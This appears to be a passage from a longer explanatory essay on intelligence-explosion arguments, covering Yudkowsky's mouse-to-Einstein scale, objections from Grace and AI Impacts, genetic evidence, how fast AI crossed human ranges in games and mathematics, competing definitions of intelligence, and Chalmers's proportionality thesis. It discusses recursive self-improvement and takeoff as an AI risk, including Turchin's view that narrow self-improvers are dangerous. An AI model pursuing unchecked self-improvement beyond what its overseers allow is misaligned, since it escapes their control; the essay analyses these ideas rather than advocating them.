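People mostly compare themselves with other people, so they tend to put the village idiot at one end of the scale of intelligence and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* uses a longer scale, which starts with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot with Einstein right beside him. The scale continues far past Einstein, toward imaginary minds such as a brain the size of Jupiter.

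Yudkowsky argues from anatomy that a dull mind and a brilliant one are similar designs. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor "engine tweaks". Their brains differ far more from a chimpanzee's than from each other.

The essay mainly argues that Einstein was nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. But the scale also suggests an argument about speed:

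1. The brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical.
2. Only a small design step therefore separates the village idiot from Einstein.
3. An AI project should get through a small design step quickly.
4. So an AI that reaches the village idiot's level will soon pass Einstein's.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates the conclusion with imaginary dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, then on Yudkowsky's scale it could match the average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day. One might otherwise expect it to take until 2050 to match Einstein.

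The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". In the comments on the essay at Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon pointed out that the scale could measure either how much work it takes to design a mind or how much the mind can accomplish. Yudkowsky's spacing is reasonable for design work, because evolution took far longer to get from the chimpanzee's ancestors to people than to produce the differences among people. The spacing is less obviously right for accomplishments, since the village idiot and the chimpanzee have contributed about equally little to physics. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics thought. He noted that a biased measure, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, can make Einstein's lead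 as large as one likes.

Even a simple biological measure leaves the spacing between minds unclear. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. According to Slate Star Codex, it is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is the larger one if we divide the figures (a factor of 5 versus 3), but the smaller one if we subtract them (2 versus 5).

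### A damaged copy of a good design

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, rejects the second step of the argument about speed. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace agrees that human brains are very similar, but argues that the smartest people may simply have "better instantiations of the same design".

She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can reach a few hundred miles per hour and others can barely move. Their owner, who is also building a car from scratch, wrongly concludes that once it reaches two miles per hour it will soon be as fast as the best of them. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may also go two miles per hour, but it already contains almost all the design work that a fast car needs. Repairing it might take an afternoon, whereas getting from the first working car to a rocket car might take two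 centuries.

The brain of a person with a severe cognitive impairment contains most of what a genius's brain contains, but a program with the same test scores as that person may contain almost none of it. Grace points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than a dead person long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

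AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why people would differ in intelligence however hard it was to improve the brain's design:

1. Every generation brings new mutations, and some of them harm the brain.
2. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but only gradually.
3. The number of harmful mutations in the population settles where selection removes them as fast as new ones appear.
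4. People carry different numbers of these mutations, so they differ in intelligence.

Suppose that each child has one new mutation that slightly lowers intelligence, and that selection removes 2% of the existing ones in each generation. The average would level off at 50 per person, where selection removes one mutation for each one added. By chance, most people would have between 36 and 64. If each mutation lowered IQ by one point, a person with 36 would score 28 points higher than a person with 64, although neither had a better design. In this calculation, the gap depends only on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm done by each mutation, so we can't infer from the range of human intelligence how hard it would be to design a better brain.

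The argument is convincing as an objection to the second step, but it doesn't show that AI will cross the human range slowly. A team could build a machine with an excellent design and a serious fault, such as a bug in its learning rule. The machine would perform like an idiot until somebody fixed the bug, and might then improve enormously in a day. But building it would take nearly all the work of building a genius.

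### What genetics says about the broken parts

The mutation argument predicts that rare genetic variants will tend to lower intelligence, because selection usually keeps harmful variants from becoming common. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 people from about the top 0.03% in intelligence with 3,253 people from the general population. It found no single variant that reliably explained very high intelligence. But among the rare variants that showed some sign of an effect, fewer than expected were more common in the highly intelligent group, which fits the prediction.

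Harmful variants also seem to matter most at the bottom of the range. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,495 British children. At age 4, rare variants that disable genes were almost four times as strongly associated with IQ near the bottom of the range (about IQ 75) as near the top (about 125). By age 16 there was no clear difference. Spain and colleagues also cite Swedish studies of three million young men. Very high intelligence ran in families in the same way as intelligence in the rest of the range, but severe intellectual disability did not, which suggests that it often comes from new mutations.

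The evidence that rare variants explain differences among most people is much weaker. Malawsky and colleagues cite estimates that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes explain about 1% of the variation in adults' cognitive performance, compared with about 20% for common variants. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* found no reliable association between a person's number of rare variants and their intelligence at age 11 or in old age. That study had only 1,596 participants and counted every variant equally, whereas Malawsky and colleagues gave more weight to genes in which damage is usually harmful. *Rare Copy Number Deletions Predict Individual Variation in Intelligence* did find an association between intelligence and missing stretches of DNA.

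Many severe disabilities can be described well as a broken part, but nobody has shown that harmful mutations explain most of the difference between an average person and Einstein. Rare variants outside the protein-coding regions may add to the 1%. Common variants may also be slightly harmful, or they may be more like different settings of the same engine, which is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by "tweaks".

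Grace's main point holds in either case, because good settings are of little use without an engine. But better settings could take a mind much further beyond Einstein than repairs could. Slate Star Codex mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average, which the article puts at an IQ of about 1,000. This assumes that thousands of small effects would keep adding up far outside the observed range, which is very uncertain.

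### From chimpanzee to human

The step from chimpanzee to human is a better test of how much a change of design can do, because the two brains differ. Hall thinks the step was a change in kind, in which human ancestors crossed "some mental watershed" and acquired a general ability to learn. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about five million years ago and are still genetically very similar. Yet there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, and at least that many humans are born every eight hours.

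Hall sees a similar contrast with the Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than those of modern humans. Their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. He suspects their minds were more specialized. This is a guess, since researchers dispute why they disappeared, and later genetic research showed that they interbred with modern humans.

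Hall's evidence shows an enormous difference in results, but a smaller difference in brains could have produced it. In the simple threshold model, a first improvement of 9 died out while one of 11 grew without limit. A small change in the brain could have had a similar effect if it let knowledge build up from one generation to the next.

Baum gave an explanation of this kind in the exchange that Yudkowsky answered in 2006. He proposed that language was enough to explain why humans and apes diverged, because it let people pass on and improve their ways of thinking. He thought even the ability to understand what others believe and want, which is much weaker in apes, might be partly a cultural invention that people pass on through bedtime stories and fiction.

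Yudkowsky agreed that much of the mind's software could be cultural, and that a human raised in isolation might not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. But he argued that culture needs a brain that can run it. A child raised in total darkness would grow up blind because vision needs light to develop properly, but the instructions for seeing come from the genes, not the light. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols, picked up some parts of human culture but could not have learned enough to attend college.

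Kanzi is good evidence that language lessons alone do not turn an ape into a person, but weaker evidence about how large the missing design step is. Yudkowsky estimates that evolution can store only about one bit of information in the genome per generation. At 20 years per generation, five million years would allow about 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes. By this very rough estimate, the changes that selection made to the human genome in that time might fit in about ten pages of text. That would make the design step small, even though evolution took five million years to make it.

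Language models complicate Yudkowsky's reply. Their design is very different from an ape's or a human's brain, yet they can absorb much of human culture from text and pass many college exams. So the ability to use that culture does not require a humanlike brain. A machine with that ability also gets at once what took humans thousands of years to work out.

Slate Star Codex suggests that the gap between the average person and Einstein may be as large as the gap between a mouse and the average person. An AI improving at a steady rate would then take a long time to cross the human range. But if evolution produced such a huge range so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the right design exists. The article compares this to whales, whose ancestors were about the size of horses. Once evolution had a body plan that could grow, it produced animals that differ in size by more than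 a bacterium and an elephant do.

### How fast AI has crossed the human range

AI's record in games does not support the idea that AI would cross the range of human ability in a day. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs played like human beginners in 1957, when the first complete program appeared. A program's rating first passed the highest human rating 49 years later, in 2006. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not prove that it was the stronger player overall. The early ratings come from poor sources, but an error of a few years would make little difference.

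For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates more than 30 years. AI Impacts counts about 40 for checkers, and AI Impacts (2020) gives shorter times for a video game and for recognizing the objects in photographs:

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
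| Checkers | Good amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 42 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best in the world, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Progress in mathematics has been faster. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 could not reliably multiply two-digit numbers. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. That month, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier.

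The last two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found many errors in the benchmark and replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. The rise is still far too large for the corrections to explain. But it took place near the top of the human range, so it doesn't show how long AI took to go from beginner to champion. Going from bad arithmetic to research-level problems took about six years, which is much faster than in chess but much longer than a day. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, though he pointed out that AI had covered it in less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years.

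FrontierMath also tests only part of a mathematician's work. Its problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and a good score does not show that a system can choose which problems are worth working on. Slate Star Codex suggests that AI may seem to spend years at human level because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. This fits Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which agents did excellent engineering but wrote papers that the reviewers rejected.

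Human chess skill might also vary unusually widely because the brain is not built for chess. Slate Star Codex imagines a child who owns a powerful computer but can use it only to play Minecraft. To get a calculator, she has to build an extremely slow one out of blocks in the game. If most people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, the worst players may be almost as bad as possible, so a program has to improve a great deal to get from their level to the champion's.

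### New designs or more computation

Much of the human range in chess comes from practice. A beginner who studies for years can become a strong player with the same brain. A commenter on Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, makes this point and concludes that the time AI took to get from beginner to champion is weak evidence about the range of general intelligence.

Programs can also become much better without a new design, as AlphaGo Zero did within days. Strong Go programs had taken decades to develop because researchers first had to find a design that could learn so well, and computers had to become fast enough to train it.

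Better programs and faster computers have both improved computer chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports matches between old and new versions of the chess program Stockfish, with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30–50% of the progress in Elo rating over about a decade to computation and the rest to better algorithms. These figures come from a small experiment with short games.

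Grace gives a reason to think that a more humanlike AI would gain more from extra hardware than chess programs have. Chess programs gained about 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. People with larger brains are slightly more intelligent on average, and from this she estimates very roughly that doubling a brain's size would add 300 points. It would then take about seven doublings to cover the 2,000 points between a beginner and a world champion, compared with 40 doublings at 50 points each. But the estimate is based on small differences between people, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a doubling.

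The causes of recent progress in mathematics are harder to separate, because companies publish little about how they build their best models. The leading models whose designs are public still use versions of the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The biggest known change was in training, where developers began rewarding models for reaching correct answers after long written reasoning. Developers also gave models much more computing time for each problem. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from new training methods and more computation, since the basic network has changed much less. But a new training method is also a design change, because it changes how the system improves.

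Test scores do not measure how different two designs are. A single design can go from terrible scores to superhuman ones, and two very different designs can get the same score. The builders of a dull machine can't predict how soon it will become brilliant unless they know whether it needs only more training and computation, which might take days, or an idea that nobody has had yet.

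## Does the capacity to improve count as intelligence?

Two machines can get the same test scores even if one needs only more training to become brilliant and the other needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Whether they are equally intelligent depends on whether intelligence includes what a system could learn to do. Writers on AI takeoff often don't say whether it does, which can make their arguments look stronger than they are.

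Psychologists have had the same disagreement about people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares many of their definitions. One is "the capacity to acquire capacity", while another includes both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person already has. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child adapts quickly to new situations but makes reasoning mistakes that an adult would avoid. Raymond Cattell dealt with this by separating *fluid intelligence*, the ability to handle new problems flexibly, from *crystallized intelligence*, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but usually has less crystallized intelligence.

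Standard intelligence tests mostly measure what people can already do. Someone who learns very fast but has had little schooling may therefore score low. In a "dynamic" test, the tester gives feedback after each problem and watches how quickly the person improves. Such tests are expensive, and the tester can easily influence the result. Legg and Hutter think a computer could do the tester's job when the subject is a machine.

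### Where four definitions put improvement

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its performance, as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Learning and machine design therefore count, but only as two activities among many.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

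Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
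- K(μ) is the description length of the environment.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from its first action onward.
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards from all the environments.

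The result, Υ, is highest for AIXI. Because V covers the whole run, an agent that starts badly and learns gets credit for what it achieves later. It is difficult to decide how much credit it should get. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle and another that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up after 640 cycles, and after 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

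Legg and Hutter let the rate at which rewards shrink over time vary between environments, as long as the total in each stays below 1. Making later rewards count for less at a fixed rate would also settle the matter, but any fixed rate makes an agent too shortsighted for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Under this measure, a seed's score already includes everything it will learn and every change it will make to itself, so the score does not rise as the seed improves. A program that will become highly intelligent therefore scores higher than its early performance suggests. Its score would change only if someone treated the later version as a new agent and measured it from the beginning.

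The measure also separates general ability from skill at one task. Deep Blue excelled at chess but would have been useless if the rules had changed. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, usually repeats the best one and sometimes tries another at random. The learner scores higher because it can pick up easy patterns in a huge number of environments. Nobody can calculate the exact scores because there is no general method for finding description lengths. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

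The AI researcher François Chollet puts improvement at the center. Thorstad mentions his 2019 definition as one way to quantify intelligence. It measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and its core is a ratio:

skill gained on new tasks, with more credit for less familiar ones ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. If experience makes up nearly all of the denominator, the first program is nearly a thousand times as intelligent by this standard. A program gets no credit for already being able to play the game well. AlphaGo Zero would score rather poorly because it needed millions of games, though it also started with less knowledge than a person brings to Go.

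Chollet created a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. But a score on these puzzles gives only the top half of the ratio. Calculating the bottom half requires knowing how much the solver had already learned from similar puzzles.

Chollet's ratio also measures how well a system learns tasks, which is different from how well it can redesign itself. People acquire new skills from very few examples but can't redesign how their neurons work. A high ratio is therefore good evidence of weak self-improvement but much poorer evidence that a system could improve its own design.

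Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Optimization* is the power to steer events toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue steered a chessboard toward winning positions. *Cross-domain* means working in many areas. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. *Efficient* separates human engineers from natural selection, which also produces good designs in many areas but takes far longer. One can think of intelligence, then, as the power to get what one wants divided by the resources it takes. Under this definition, improvement counts as intelligence only if it helps the system reach its goal.

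### Two systems that change places

Suppose that system A starts with a performance of 100 and gains 5% every cycle, while system B starts at 10 and gains 30%. B overtakes A in the eleventh cycle:

| Cycles completed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 128 | 37 |
| 10 | 163 | 138 |
| 11 | 171 | 179 |
| 20 | 265 | 1,900 |

If intelligence means present performance, B starts out one-tenth as intelligent as A. A is the better choice for a job that must be done today, but B is a better starting point for self-improvement.

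The Legg-Hutter measure doesn't give such a simple answer. Suppose an environment rewards each system in proportion to its level, at the start and after every cycle, but cuts the reward per unit of level by a fixed percentage each cycle so that the total stays finite. (Dividing every reward by the same large number keeps the total below 1.) If the cut is 30%, A receives 3.4 times as much total reward as B. If it is 24%, B receives 1.7 times as much as A. A small difference in how quickly the rewards shrink reverses the order, and the full measure adds up rewards from infinitely many environments.

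Which system is more intelligent by Chollet's ratio depends on the scale chosen for skill and on how much experience each system uses per cycle. In the first cycle A gains 5 points and B gains 3, and B does not gain more points in a cycle than A until the fourth. In percentages, B is ahead from the start. Yudkowsky's definition also requires a deadline. A is much better at reaching a goal five cycles away, and B is much better at reaching one twenty cycles away, unless B uses so many computers on the way that its advantage isn't worth them.

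The example also assumes that everyone knows the growth rates. In practice, the builders would know only that B scores 10. If they watched it for a cycle and saw it reach 13, the gain might be due to an easy improvement or a lucky test. The weaker language model in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment began ahead of GPT-4 and then got worse, so a system's current score doesn't reliably predict its later performance.

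### Four awkward cases

The definitions differ even more on systems that perform well but have little capacity to improve, or the reverse. The judgments below are rough inferences from the definitions. The last row is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system that is below human level at everything except AI research.

| System | Good | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
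| Infant | Very low | Depends on how long rewards last | Probably high | Very low |
| Untrained network and its training program | Very low | Depends on how long rewards last | Probably low | Very low |
| Frozen model that performs brilliantly but never learns | High, except at learning | Low wherever it has to find out what pays | Zero | High in the areas it knows |
| AI-research specialist | Low, except at one activity | Depends on how it learns | Depends on how it learns | Low in most areas |

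An infant and an untrained network both fail almost every test, but the infant needs much less experience to learn. A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words while learning to talk fluently, whereas leading language models train on trillions. Part of the child's advantage comes from knowledge that evolution built in, which is why Chollet's ratio accounts for built-in knowledge.

Whether an untrained network has the capacity to improve depends on what we count as part of the system. The network alone is a list of random numbers and will never learn anything, but with a training program, a large amount of text and many computers, it can become a language model. An infant also needs caregivers to learn much.

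A model that could not learn at all would fall short of Good's standard, because learning a new language or game is an intellectual activity. Today's frozen models can still use what they read during a task, although their weights do not change. Even if such a model forgot everything when the task ended, it could spend a week on research, design a better model and hand over the plans. Recursive self-improvement could then continue through a series of systems, none of which remembers anything from one project to the next.

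Bostrom's specialist matters more for takeoff than its overall ability suggests. Suppose we score it on ten activities, with human level at 100. It gets 20 on nine of them and 150 on AI research, so its average is 33. It might already be able to build its own successor, even though its average makes it look harmless. Turchin also thinks dangerous self-improvement could begin in a system with lopsided ability, for example at writing code, and he gives Eurisko as an early example of a narrow self-improver. He considers such systems especially dangerous because they may be unable to understand people or their goals.

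Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't matter whether we call the specialist intelligent, because "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality". He compares the question to asking early scientists, who want to know why fire is hot, to define "fire". If they define it as the release of phlogiston, a substance people once thought burning things gave off, they build a mistaken theory into their question. They would do better to point at the bright, hot stuff coming out of the sticks. Similarly, if a program can write its own successors and build new technology with them, people will have to deal with it whether or not they call it intelligent.

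He is right about what will happen, but definitions still affect what people can correctly infer. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap handled a similar dispute about probability. Carnap found that people used the word for two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. Neither use was wrong, but arguments went wrong when people did not say which one they meant. Chen wants one definition of intelligence for both people and machines, and proposes the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. For questions about takeoff, Carnap's approach of separating the meanings seems better. Level of performance and capacity to improve are both useful ideas, and combining them in one score would hide the difference between A and B.

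### Does the explosion follow by definition?

The short argument for an intelligence explosion uses "more intelligent" several times:

1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than they are.
2. A machine that is more intelligent than its builders can build one that is more intelligent than itself.
3. The same is true of every later machine, so intelligence keeps rising.

The argument for an intelligence explosion has two premises: machines will become more intelligent than people, and a more intelligent machine will be better at making intelligent machines. If "more intelligent" means better at a wide range of tasks, test scores are good evidence for the first premise, but the second could be false, because a machine might be better than people at law, medicine and chess and no better at AI research. If it means better at making intelligent machines, the second premise is much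 closer to being true by definition, but success at law, medicine and chess no longer supports the first. An argument that uses the first meaning in one premise and the second in the other equivocates, so test scores don't support its prediction of an explosion.

This is a fair criticism of many casual versions of the argument. It is less damaging to Good's version, because he requires his machine to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, including designing machines. But that requirement makes the machine harder to build, and high scores on other tasks don't show that anyone is close to building it.

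People can rule out self-improvement by definition just as easily. Yudkowsky mentions a definition by Selmer Bringsjord under which an ordinary computer improves itself only if it becomes a hypercomputer, a machine that can calculate things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, objects that this has little to do with intelligence as people usually understand it. If human brains can calculate only what ordinary computers can, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and so could an AI far more intelligent than Einstein.

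### Chalmers's version without the word

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a version of the argument that avoids equivocation. He first identifies its most important assumption, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*. This is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He then shows that the argument does not need the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity G, which could be programming ability, and three assumptions:

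1. People can create a system with more G than they have.
2. When one system has more G than another, the best system it can create is ahead by at least the same proportion.
3. Some other capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science, rises when G rises far enough.

Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a machine with a G of 110. The machine is 10% ahead of people, so by the second assumption it can build something at least 10% better than the best people can build, with a G of at least 121. That machine can build one with a G of at least 133, and so on. After 49 generations, G is more than a hundred times the human level. H will rise too, though perhaps much more slowly.

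In terms of the feedback multiplier, the second assumption means that k is at least 1 when we measure gains in percentages. If k stayed at 0.5, G would level off. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements like this reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such a series, because each machine must be ahead of the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the mathematical objection, but defending the proportionality thesis still requires showing that machines can keep making gains of that size.

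The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at a month each, but nearly five centuries if each needed ten years of work on new chip factories. Chalmers adds a separate assumption, that AI running on faster hardware should shorten the steps. The machines also might not use their abilities. A disaster could stop them, people could prevent further research, or the machines might not want to create successors. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation or active prevention the most likely obstacle.

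Chalmers's version is useful for the question of the idiot and the genius because it doesn't require the first machine to be intelligent. He says that a system far below human level could in principle start the process if it and its successors could each improve themselves or design something better. He doesn't find it obvious that any such system exists. Humans are still the clearest example of a designer that might start the process, since they may be able to build an AI more capable than themselves. So a seed could be bad at everything except G, but it would need enough G to get started.

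### What would support the proportionality thesis

Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument for the thesis. He finds it plausible partly because small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person of his time invented nothing of comparable importance. This shows that good designers can matter enormously, but it is weak evidence for the thesis because Turing built on earlier mathematics and we picked him out after he had succeeded. Computers also did not give the next generation of inventors better brains, so the example covers only one step of the process.

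The argument can fail even when its form looks convincing. A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a version about teaching. A "superteacher" is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Almost nobody expects this to happen. We may not know how to train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the human brain limits what every pupil can learn. AI designers may avoid the last problem because they can change the learner itself, but they still face the first two.

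A real test would give several designers with different amounts of G the same computers, data and time, and measure the G of the best system each one builds. If the designers with more G also built the systems with more G, at one level of ability after another, that would be good evidence for the thesis. The experiments with self-rewriting agents resemble this test, but the agents mostly changed the scaffold around a frozen model, and people supplied the tests. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.6 for k concerns the AI industry as a whole, and it depends on how much their index of ability reflects the ability to do research.

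The choice of scale can also decide the result. Chalmers points out that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for another. For example, the machines with a G of 100, 110, 121 and 133 score 2.00, 2.04, 2.08 and 2.12 when measured by the base-10 logarithm of G. On this scale, the first step is an increase of about 2% and the 49th only about 1%, so the same machines no longer show proportional growth. Researchers therefore need to fix the scale before the test and tie it to something that matters in practice, such as how long a system takes to complete a research project.

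Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries he answered concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the whole argument might depend on it. The thesis is a claim about what happens when designers get better. Only a record of designers and their designs can confirm it, so defining intelligence more carefully would not have helped much.

### If intelligence is not one quantity

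Some critics reject talk of an intelligence explosion because they think intelligence is not a single thing that can increase. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether it is. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Louis Thurstone listed seven primary abilities instead, and J. P. Guilford's theory had 120 categories, later 150. Many psychologists now combine the two views, with *g* at the top and more specialized abilities below it.

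Even if *g* is real, it describes how abilities correlate in people. A person who can prove difficult theorems can almost certainly plan a dinner, but we shouldn't assume the same of a machine. Turchin argues that a single number is misleading even when comparing machines that do the same kind of work. One AI might solve ten out of ten problems of difficulty 100, and another might solve nine out of ten of difficulty 110 and fail badly on the last. Their averages are about the same, but the first would be a better driver and the second a better scientist. He proposes measuring how likely an AI is to solve each kind of problem, which would give a landscape of abilities instead of a single score.

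This objection is strong against arguments that rely on a curve of intelligence over time. A claim that intelligence will double in a few months means little until someone explains what would double. Thorstad's example is the claim that the intelligence of AI has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. Doubling every two years gives that number, which makes sense for computer chips, but it is hard to see what it would mean for intelligence. The scale from the mouse to Einstein has a similar weakness when used to predict dates.

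Good's argument survives better because his definition does not require a single scale. A machine can surpass people at every activity even if its performance on them can't be combined into one score. The step from one generation to the next depends only on the ability to design AI. Chalmers's version survives for the same reason if G is the ability to design AI. The threshold argument also survives if k measures how much AI research speeds up when AI gets better at research.

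However, an explosion in the ability to design AI would not automatically make the machines good at anything else. Someone who expects them to cure diseases, win wars or manipulate governments needs evidence that these abilities rise with G. Chalmers thinks many will, because a very good designer that lacks some ability could create another system that has it. For example, an AI that knows no medicine might build an excellent AI doctor. This is plausible if the designer can tell a good doctor from a bad one, but that may require a clinical trial that takes years.

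The ability to design AI may not be one quantity either. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents were excellent engineers but poor judges of their own research. If better engineering does not lead to better judgment, G could stop rising while some of its parts continue to improve. Chalmers allows for two capacities that strengthen each other instead of one that strengthens itself, so the argument could still work if engineering and judgment improved together. Its supporters would then need evidence about both capacities and whether progress in one leads to progress in the other.
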